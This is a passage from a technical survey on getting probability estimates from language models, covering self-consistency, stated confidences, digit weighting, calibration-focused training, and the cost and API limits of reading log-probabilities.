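Combining self-consistency with stated confidence over two replies did better than using either score alone over eight. Two replies can only agree or disagree, so self-consistency leaves most questions tied, and the stated confidences break the ties. The two scores also ranked questions quite differently when there were few replies, especially in mathematics, and their rankings became more similar as replies were added. The exact weights made little difference as long as both scores counted.

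The combined score from two replies had an AUROC 0.129 higher than one stated confidence in mathematics and 0.064 higher in each of the other domains. Del and colleagues suggest that the larger gain in mathematics fits the heavy use of mathematics in training reasoning models. But one of the three mathematical tasks was a set of only 60 competition problems, where AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895. The gains on the two larger tasks were 0.068 and 0.090, so most of the difference between the domains comes from those 60 problems. Law was the hardest subject. The combined score reached only 0.681 there even with eight replies, and self-consistency did better than stated confidence.

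All these results are AUROC figures, which measure only how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so a combined score of 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance of being right. The method also gives no soft label over the four options, because the score covers only the leading answer and two replies can name at most two options.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. They attribute this to chains of thought in which a model explores alternatives and backtracks, adjusting its confidence as it goes.

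## Asking the model to state its probabilities

A model can state its probabilities in a single reply, even if its operator hides the token probabilities. The wording of the request determines what the numbers are meant to estimate. The answer to "How likely is each option to be correct?" should give each option's probability of being correct, while the answer to "What share of voters would choose each option?" should give how a population's choices are distributed.

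### Forms of request

The table shows four common requests, with a possible reply to each for the running example. Each prompt begins with a question and its options.

| Form | The prompt ends with | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence | "Give your answer and the probability that it is correct." | A, 70% |
| Several guesses | "Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is correct." | A 70%, B 20% |
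| Full distribution | "Give the probability that each option is correct. The probabilities must sum to 100%." | A 70%, B 20%, C 5%, D 5% |
| Simulated draws | "Imagine 30 independent attempts at this question and list the answers." | ABAAACAABA AABADAABAA CABABAAABA |

A single confidence of 70% in A doesn't show how the other 30% is divided among B, C and D, so it can't serve as a soft label over four options. Adding a second guess at 20% still leaves 10% unassigned. For open questions, which have no fixed list of options, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, had models add "None of the above" to cover the probability of answers they had not named.

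The simulated draws contain 20 As, 7 Bs, 2 Cs and 1 D, so the estimates are 0.667, 0.233, 0.067 and 0.033. The letters are not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context and can adjust the counts. The standard error for repeated sampling therefore does not apply. A list of 30 letters also can't represent a probability between 0 and 0.033.

### Early designs

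In the earliest version of this method, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions and its own answers, labelling each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. The label doesn't reflect how easy the individual question is, so "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

Training a model to state its probabilities on addition and subtraction transferred only in part to other kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated probabilities did best, with a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the token probabilities of the answers and 0.341 for a constant confidence. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did best, at 0.104, and the stated probabilities did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153).

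*Just Ask for Calibration* used prompts without any training. It asked five chat models for one, two or four guesses with a probability for each, and took the highest probability as the model's confidence. The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. On science exam questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.201 with one guess, 0.140 with two and 0.056 with four. On trivia questions, it rose from 0.024 with one guess to 0.041 with four. The extra guesses did not make GPT-4's errors on the science questions easier to identify, so they seem mainly to have lowered its confidence, which rescaling with labelled examples can also do.

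Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, divided the task into a prompt, a way of sampling several replies and a rule for combining them. With one prompt, they asked the model for its confidence in each step of its reasoning and multiplied these together, so that five steps at 95% give 77%. With another, they showed the model its answer in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct. They did this because people often find others' mistakes more easily than their own. They also added misleading hints to see whether the answer changed. No combination was consistently best, and all did poorly on questions that require professional knowledge.

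### Round numbers and overconfidence

Most of the confidences that Xiong and colleagues collected were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Newer models do much the same. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model gave only eight different values across the whole dataset: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its confidences were 95%.

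This limits how finely a user can set a confidence threshold. Suppose we accept the model's classification only above some confidence and leave the other sentences to a person. One threshold left 23.6% of the sentences unclassified, and the model was right on 97.9% of the rest. The next available threshold left 39.7% unclassified and raised accuracy to 98.7%. Someone who needed 98% accuracy had to use the second threshold and leave another 16% of the sentences to a person.

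*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that the clustering persists in models from 2026. Jhang asked models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 how likely a statement about a scene was, before and after they read one more sentence of evidence. When asked for a single number, the models mostly gave answers at the ends of the scale. Asking for five candidate estimates with weights, and taking their weighted average, reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In some set-ups, however, the averaged estimates also changed less after the new evidence. The scenes have no known true probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show which numbers were more accurate.

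When tested on questions with known answers, models often give high probabilities to wrong answers. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was right 42% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.564, which corresponds to an average stated confidence of about 98%. Qwen3-4B was right 16% of the time, with an average stated confidence of about 97%.

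### Numbers that contradict one another

A model asked for several guesses may give A 80% and B 30%, although at most one of them can be correct. We can ask it to make the numbers sum to 100%, or divide each number by the total, which gives 0.727 and 0.273. Wang and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-4B on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Treatment of the sum | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
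| No requirement | 0.391 | 0.629 |
| The prompt requires a sum of 1 | 0.202 | 0.670 |
| The researchers divide by the total | 0.145 | 0.645 |

Dividing the confidences by their total gave the lowest ECE, but the gain came from the hardest questions, where the model gave several options similar confidences and division sharply reduced the highest one. Having the model balance the confidences itself was better for separating right answers from wrong ones.

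Contradictions are harder to see when the numbers come from separate replies. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) collected 517 claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. For each claim, they wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They asked seven models for the probability of each statement in a separate prompt, and usually averaged five replies.

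The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 100%. The sum was off by more than 10 points for 72% of the claims on average across the models, with 59% for GPT-4o and 94% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A more specific version of a claim should be less probable than the original, but the models gave it a lower number in only 58% of pairs. This test counts ties as failures, so rounding may explain some of the failures. Having the models reason before answering barely changed either result.

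Asking for a full distribution avoids visible contradictions of this kind, because the model writes all the numbers together and can make them sum to one, but this isn't evidence that the individual numbers are right.

### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95%", it also gives some probability to digits that it did not write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to calculate an average:

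confidence = Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit of the model's stated percentage is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.1. After the model writes the 9, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The tens contribute 86 and the units 4, so the estimate is 90% instead of the 95% given by the most likely digits.

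The formula is approximate, because the probabilities for the units digit apply only when the tens digit is 9. They might differ after an 8, and finding out would require running the model again with the 8 in place. But the tens digit matters most, and in this example the error can't exceed 1.5 points. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token. Freedman and Toni use a version for models that write the whole number as one token. If "95" has probability 0.803, "90" has 0.179 and three other numbers share the rest, the weighted average is about 94.

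On the film reviews, weighting the digits raised the number of distinct confidences from 8 to 630. Reaching 98% accuracy then meant leaving 28.1% of the sentences unclassified, down from 39.7%. But over four datasets the confidences remained about as overconfident, with ECE falling only from 0.235 to 0.234, and AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

Freedman and Toni's results fit this. With the weighted average, GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability in 76% of pairs, up from 66%, probably in part because there were fewer ties. The share of claims whose probability and that of their negation added up to more than 10 points above or below 100% stayed almost the same, at 58%. Weighting also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with many of the closed models for which people rely on stated numbers.

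### How interpolation changed the rankings

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared methods by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects a growing share of the least confident ones. A method with only a few distinct confidences gives only a few points on the curve, so the area depends on how we fill the gaps between them.

Suppose a method gives every answer the same confidence, and 60% of the answers are right. The user can only keep them all or reject them all. By convention, accuracy is 1 when no answers remain. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from 0.6 to 1, and the area under it is 0.80, even though the confidence contains no information. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at 0.6 until a threshold changes it, which gives an area of 0.60.

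The results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, show how much this matters:

| Method | Linear | Rank | Stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four replies | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

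Under stepwise interpolation, agreement among four replies drops from the best method to the worst. The token probability keeps its score because it takes so many values that there are no large gaps to interpolate. Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to recommend the stepwise version, since linear interpolation gives a method credit for thresholds that no user could choose. Digit weighting scores 0.736 stepwise, slightly higher than averaging four stated confidences, and needs one reply instead of four. Published code often uses linear interpolation, so rankings from older papers may not hold for methods with few distinct values.

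### A full distribution or a single confidence

Wang and colleagues compared one confidence, two guesses and a full distribution, with reasoning before the numbers in each case. Accuracy was nearly the same with all three. These are the averages for the three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model | ECE, one confidence | ECE, two guesses | ECE, full distribution | AUROC, one confidence | AUROC, full distribution |
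|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.656 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.689 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The full distribution was best on both measures for every model. A longer prompt that told the model to consider alternatives and sources of uncertainty did not improve results further, so the benefit seems to come from having to produce a distribution. GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length by default, also had a lower average ECE over five datasets, down from 0.154 to 0.104.

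Part of the improvement comes from lower confidence, which helps only where confidence was too high. On MedQA, an easier medical exam on which GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, the full distribution raised ECE from 0.053 to 0.073 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.029 to 0.096 for DeepSeek-V3. On the much harder MedXpertQA, it lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.564 to 0.290.

The method also did badly on competition mathematics problems without listed options. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0% when it had to give a distribution, and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step derivation leads to one answer and leaves few plausible alternatives to name.

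All these figures cover only the probability of the leading answer. Wang and colleagues also scored Qwen3-4B's whole distributions, using a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all options and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The model scored 0.387 on MedQA and 1.190 on MedXpertQA. Giving every option the same probability always scores below 1, so on MedXpertQA, which has the hardest questions, the model's distributions were worse than equal probabilities. This comparison is worth making on one's own questions before using stated distributions as soft labels.

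### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers pays as much for a lucky guess as for an answer that was almost certain to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². In the running example, A has a 66.7% chance of being correct. If the model answers A, it gets an average reward of 0.445 when it states 66.7%, but only 0.365 when it states 95%. If it answers B and states 24.5%, it gets an average of 0.060. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the most likely answer and stating its true probability.

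The logarithmic score would not work here, although it is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, because its penalty has no upper limit. Suppose the best available answer is right half the time. If the model gave that answer with 50% confidence, its average reward under the logarithmic score would be 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.693, or −0.193. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of 0. With the Brier penalty, the uncertain answer has an average reward of 0.25, which is higher than the 0 for the deliberately wrong one.

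Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. On new questions of this kind, ECE was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model. This is a large improvement, but a gap of 21 points is still too wide to use the stated numbers as probabilities on unfamiliar questions.

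The trained model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before the number. Without this analysis, its ECE on the familiar questions rose to 0.09. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward. When the trained model gave different answers to the same question in separate replies, its confidences in them still often summed to more than one on unfamiliar datasets.

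Wang and colleagues adapted this reward to full distributions, setting it to −1 whenever the probabilities do not sum to one. After training, Qwen3-4B's ECE on multiple-choice questions was 0.180 with a full distribution and 0.318 with a single confidence. The reward still scores only the leading answer, so it does not directly correct how the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers. On MedXpertQA, the score for the whole distribution improved only from 1.190 to 1.124.

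### Fine-tuning on sampled frequencies

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, use repeated sampling to produce the training labels, so that the finished model needs only one reply. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 100 replies to each of 20,000 questions with known answers, and calculate the share of each answer.
2. Fit an isotonic regression, a curve that never falls, to convert each share into the rate at which such answers are correct.
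3. Replace the resulting probability with one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
4. Fine-tune the model to give an answer followed by the phrase.

For example, if answers with a 90% share are right only 70% of the time, the model learns to label them "high confidence", which covers 60% to 80%. The table compares the trained models with the original ones, which were only asked to state their confidence. SocialIQA is a set of questions about social situations.

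| Model and dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

The phrases separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the original confidences did. On MMLU, the Llama model was right on 76% of the answers to which it gave its highest confidence, compared with 53% of all answers. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 8 points, which is considerable, though Hager and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small. Fine-tuning on wrong answers labelled with low confidence can teach the model the wrong answers as well as the confidence, so they adjust the number of such examples.

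Training a model to state its confidence can be useless if the data leave out questions it tends to get wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B and set the target confidence by how many were correct. The pre-registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, and training on them lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli restored the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidences in shuffled order reached 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format.

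That second experiment was unplanned and covers one small model. The trained model also gave a probability of either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers it rated at 5% were right 22% of the time, and those it rated at 95% were right 77% of the time, so both ratings were about 17 points too extreme. The labels caused this, because for 85% of the training questions the ten sampled answers were either all right or all wrong. A model trained on such labels learns to sort answers into two groups, which is useful for finding errors but gives poor probabilities.

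### Whether stated numbers reflect internal states

A stated confidence could be a phrase the model has learned to attach to answers, or it could depend on some internal assessment of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token. They replaced the activations at the line break after an answer with those from a different question. When activations from a low-confidence answer replaced those from a high-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence. The reverse replacement raised its stated confidence. Swaps between answers of similar confidence did not consistently raise or lower it.

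In these prompts, the line break comes before the request for a confidence, and the model can't use text that comes later. It must therefore have computed the assessment before the request and retrieved it afterwards. Blocking the later position's access to the question and answer had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does not recompute its confidence when asked.

The assessment is also more than a report of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that models have no privileged access to their own token probabilities when they answer questions about language.

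A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate even when it draws on internal signals. In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, and the average log-probability of the answer did slightly better, at 0.75. The gap was much wider in the smaller model that Cacioli studied. Before fine-tuning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, but a simple classifier trained on its activations reached 0.805. The activations therefore contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence left out, but extracting it requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Cacioli also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions.

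## Cost, agreement and reliability compared

Many of the newest commercial models don't return token log-probabilities, so their users have to rely on repeated sampling or stated probabilities. People who use older or open models can choose among all three methods, and the choice affects both the cost and the result.

### Access to log-probabilities

According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol support neither log-probabilities nor a temperature setting. Developers who ran an earlier model with reasoning off should now set it to "low", so they can no longer count on an immediate answer. GPT-5.2 supports both, but only with reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Requesting log-probabilities with reasoning on returns an error, as does requesting them from the original GPT-5, whether reasoning is on or off.

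Where OpenAI returns log-probabilities, a user can request the 20 most probable tokens at each position. A developer posted a working example for GPT-4.1 nano in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, also documents a limit of 20 for Google's Gemini models. Twenty is usually enough for four options, because the answer letters take up at most eight places, counting variants with a leading space. If a letter is missing from the list, its probability is at most the remainder, so if the 20 tokens total 99.8%, the missing letter has at most 0.2%.

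Requiring replies to follow a fixed data structure can also remove the log-probabilities. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list under this requirement, while GPT-4.1 still returned the values.

Anthropic's interface accepts requests written for OpenAI's models, but it ignores the log-probability setting and returns no log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. From Claude 4.7 onwards, users can't lower the temperature below 1 or change top-p from its default of 0.99. Repeated sampling therefore estimates the distribution at temperature 1, without the least probable tokens. In the running example, where A to D have probabilities 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033, all four letters can still be sampled, because the first three add up to 0.967, which is below the 0.99 cut-off. An option with a probability of 0.5% could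 be excluded. Each request returns one reply, so thirty samples take thirty requests. By default, Claude 5 models also reason before they answer.

Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but the Gemini 3 series no longer returns them. A developer who requested them from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro received an error message (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). When a user asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault, the reply was that the 3.x models are working as intended (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

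Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities when J_Kvt wrote, but since September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them. On 1 December it announced that it would start routing requests for these models automatically, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings in July. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them, according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's website, so a request that sets the temperature to 0.7 can run without an error even though the setting has no effect.

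Some commercial models still allow all three methods. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) obtained log-probabilities from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for *Speak vs. Know*, a study of simulated survey answers. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the logit of every token.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | No | Fixed |
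| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Yes | Adjustable |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, for 20 tokens | Adjustable |
| Claude 4.7 and later | No | Fixed at 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored |
| Open model on own hardware | Yes, for all tokens | Adjustable |

### The cost of 10,000 questions

GPT-5.2 is a convenient example because it supports all three methods when reasoning is off. OpenAI charges $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for it. With n replies to each question, the cost per question is

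cost = n · (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose that a question with four options and a short instruction takes 150 tokens, or 200 with the longer instruction for a verbalised distribution. A letter takes one output token and a written distribution takes 30. Reasoning, where we use it, adds 500 output tokens to each reply. The totals for 10,000 questions are:

| Method | Replies per question | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost |
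|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Log-probabilities | 1 | 1.5 | 0.01 | $3 |
| Log-probabilities, four option orders | 4 | 6 | 0.04 | $11 |
| Verbalised distribution | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | $8 |
| Repeated sampling | 30 | 45 | 0.3 | $83 |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Log-probabilities after one chain | 1 | 1.5 | 5.01 | $73 |
| Verbalised distribution | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | $78 |
| Repeated sampling | 30 | 45 | 150.3 | $2,183 |

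Without reasoning, 95% of the cost of repeated sampling comes from sending the same question thirty times. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. If that discount applied to every repeat, the cost would fall from $83 to about $14. With reasoning, output makes up 96% of the cost, so the same discount would save only about 3%.

Estimating the probability of option A with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,200 replies per question, which would cost about $6,100 without reasoning. A single readout of the log-probabilities gives the exact distribution for $3. A user with access to the log-probabilities therefore has no reason to sample one-letter replies, except to check that the model's written answers match its first-token probabilities.

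Getting log-probabilities after one chain of thought requires a workaround, since GPT-5.2 doesn't return them with its reasoning setting on. OpenAI suggests that developers who leave the setting off can prompt the model to outline its steps in the reply. The user can then read the probability of the answer letter that follows those steps. Like any probability read after a chain of thought, it reflects only the uncertainty that remains after that chain. Averaging over thirty chains would cost as much as sampling thirty reasoned answers.

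The assumed 500 tokens of reasoning is a low estimate. At 5,000 tokens, one verbalised distribution per question would cost about $708 in total, and thirty sampled answers per question about $21,000. With a limited budget for a reasoning model, the choice is often between one verbalised distribution for every question and thirty samples for a few hundred questions.

### Stated distributions come closer to human opinion

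Meister and colleagues made the first direct comparison of token probabilities, verbalised distributions and listed draws, in which the model writes 30 simulated answers in one reply. They first told GPT-4 the chance of heads and instructed it to simulate a coin flip. The probabilities of the tokens "H" and "T" were far from the stated chance. GPT-4 did much better when it wrote the probabilities or listed 30 flips. In the list, the token probability of heads changed from one position to the next, which confirms that listed draws don't behave like 30 separate replies.

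They then compared the methods with real opinions from three sources. They took 100 contentious questions from US surveys, 100 from international surveys, and readers' ratings of how likely they were to read each of 235 books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and half of the set-ups also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. These are the average total variation distances from the group's actual answers:

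| Model | Verbalised | 30 listed draws | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

For all three models that exposed token probabilities, the unadjusted probabilities scored worse than the 0.363 obtained by giving every option the same probability. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 would have done no better, since it estimates those same probabilities.

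Listed draws come second, but part of their error is unavoidable. Meister and colleagues calculate that even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, so some of the difference between 0.229 and 0.278 for GPT-4 may come from the length of the list.

The last column shows how much of the problem comes from token probabilities being too sharp. Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that brought them closest to the human answers, so these figures are a best case. The adjustment removed most of GPT-4's disadvantage but hardly helped Llama 3. Llama 3's token probabilities must also have favoured the wrong options, and changing the temperature can't correct that.

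The two methods also used different instructions. *Speak vs. Know* reproduces prompts with the same structure. The prompt for token probabilities tells the model to simulate an answer from the group and reply with one letter, while the prompt for the verbalised distribution tells it to give the distribution of the group's answers. A model that responds to the first prompt with the most typical answer isn't obviously making a mistake, but its letter probabilities are then a poor estimate of the population spread. This excuse is weaker for the coin test, because someone simulating a biased coin should sometimes produce tails.

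A distance of 0.229 is still a large error. Meister and colleagues also recruited people to guess the groups' answers on two of the datasets. On those two, the distance was 0.250 for the people's guesses and 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalised distributions. The researchers point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about one another, and that the models are little better.

Some errors were stereotypes. Models given only the label "Democrat" assigned "very likely to read" an average of 25% across the books, compared with 12% among the Democrats in the study, and assigned "very unlikely" 13%, compared with 33%. Including the group's real answers to similar questions greatly reduced these errors.

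### The two distributions often have different top answers

Verbalised distributions and token probabilities differ in more than flatness, since they often disagree on the most likely option. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in three open models on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. When the prompt named no group, the methods had the same top answer on 68.1% of the questions for Qwen2.5-72B, 61.1% for Llama-3.1-70B and 56.2% for OLMo-3.1-32B. Asking the models to answer as a typical person from a particular country changed these figures to 64.9%, 62.5% and 60.5%.

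Neither method was clearly better at identifying the most popular human answer. Liu and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit for a neighbouring point on an ordered scale. The verbalised distributions scored 0.809, 0.791 and 0.765 for the three models, and the token probabilities scored 0.799, 0.813 and 0.748. The advantage of verbalised distributions was that their spread was closer to that of the human answers. The human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means certainty and 1 means equal probabilities. The verbalised distributions were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were much too sharp, at 0.17 to 0.51.

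A flat distribution can score well by coincidence. OLMo's verbalised distributions came closer to public opinion in Mongolia than in all but one of the other 65 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly across the options, so any flat distribution would score well there. Comparing each group's score with that of a uniform guess would expose this problem.

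Liu and colleagues call the token probabilities the model's behaviour and the verbalised distribution its knowledge. They object that a verbalised distribution can earn a high score while its top answer is one that the model wouldn't give. Their remedy is a weighted average:

P = w · P(token) + (1 − w) · P(verbalised)

Suppose the two methods give these results for a survey question:

| | A | B | C | D |
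|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Verbalised distribution | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mixture with w = 0.2 | 0.420 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.082 |

The model answers A, but its verbalised distribution favours B. Mixing in the token probabilities with any weight above 0.11 puts A first, and a weight of w = 0.2 keeps much of the verbalised distribution's shape. Liu and colleagues fit the weight to keep the mixture close to the verbalised distribution, with a penalty whenever the mixture and the token probabilities have different top answers. They use human answers only to choose the penalty's strength.

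Across six models and the three sources of opinion that Meister and colleagues used, the mixture raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the average distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. Weights fitted on one dataset worked well on the others, with one exception.

The loss of accuracy, which Liu and colleagues call slight, looks larger when compared with the advantage over a uniform guess. If that guess is about as far off here as in Meister and colleagues' results (a distance of 0.363), the verbalised distributions beat it by 0.075 and the mixture by only 0.025, so the mixture loses about two thirds of the advantage. The gain in agreement is also partly built in, because adding some of the token probabilities pulls the top answer towards theirs. Liu and colleagues judge the result by subtracting the distance from the agreement rate, which gives a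 percentage point of each the same weight, although few applications would value them equally.

The mixture's average entropy was 0.73, closer to the human figure of 0.75 for these datasets than the verbalised distributions' 0.85. Its spread was therefore about right, but it was further from human opinion than the verbalised distributions were because it put more probability on the wrong options. The verbalised distribution alone is better for estimating what people think, and the token probabilities alone are better for predicting what the model will answer, provided that it replies with a single letter and doesn't reason first. The mixture is useful when one distribution has to serve both purposes.

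### Three hundred replies and two airports

The methods can disagree much more when there are many options. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B which of 300 US airports a traveller from Indianapolis would fly to. In a pilot test, they asked for a single destination 300 times. At temperature 0.2, every reply was Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, 97% were O'Hare and 3% Chicago Midway.

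Huang and colleagues also asked the model for a probability for every airport. At temperature 0.2, twenty such replies named 35 airports in total, and the entropy was 3.97 bits, compared with 0.18 bits for the single choices at temperature 1. They attribute the 35 airports to a single reply, but the note to their table gives 35 as the total for all twenty. In their main experiment, one reply named 19 airports and twenty replies named 32. Whether counted over one reply or twenty, this is far more than the two airports named in 300 single-choice replies.

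Repeated sampling captured the model's answer distribution quite precisely, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it fails to capture the distribution. A share of 97% in 300 replies has a standard error of about one percentage point. A program that uses this model to pick one destination per traveller will send nearly everyone to O'Hare, as the 300 replies predict. But the replies are useless as an estimate of where travellers go, because real travellers from Indianapolis don't all fly to Chicago.

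Huang and colleagues compare the verbalised replies with one another and with those of other models, but they don't test whether the distributions are good estimates of real travel. The most probable destinations stabilised after a few replies, while the less probable ones kept changing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model named 29 airports in one reply and 100 over twenty. Averaging several verbalised replies is therefore worthwhile when the small probabilities matter.

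Huang and colleagues found that different models gave very different distributions. They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Llama models of three sizes differed from one another by 0.36 to 0.50, and two sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. Changing the description of the traveller or the place of departure shifted a model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33. A stable answer from one model is weak evidence of accuracy, since another model can give a different answer just as consistently.

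Reading the logits was impractical for a choice among 300 airports. Airport codes can take several tokens, so Huang and colleagues estimate that one distribution would need 300 to 900 runs of the model. Most providers also return only the most probable tokens, which would leave out nearly all the airports. Sampling would take thousands of replies to estimate the small probabilities. For long lists, a verbalised distribution may be the only practical method, even if nobody has checked its accuracy.

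### The same answer in a different prompt

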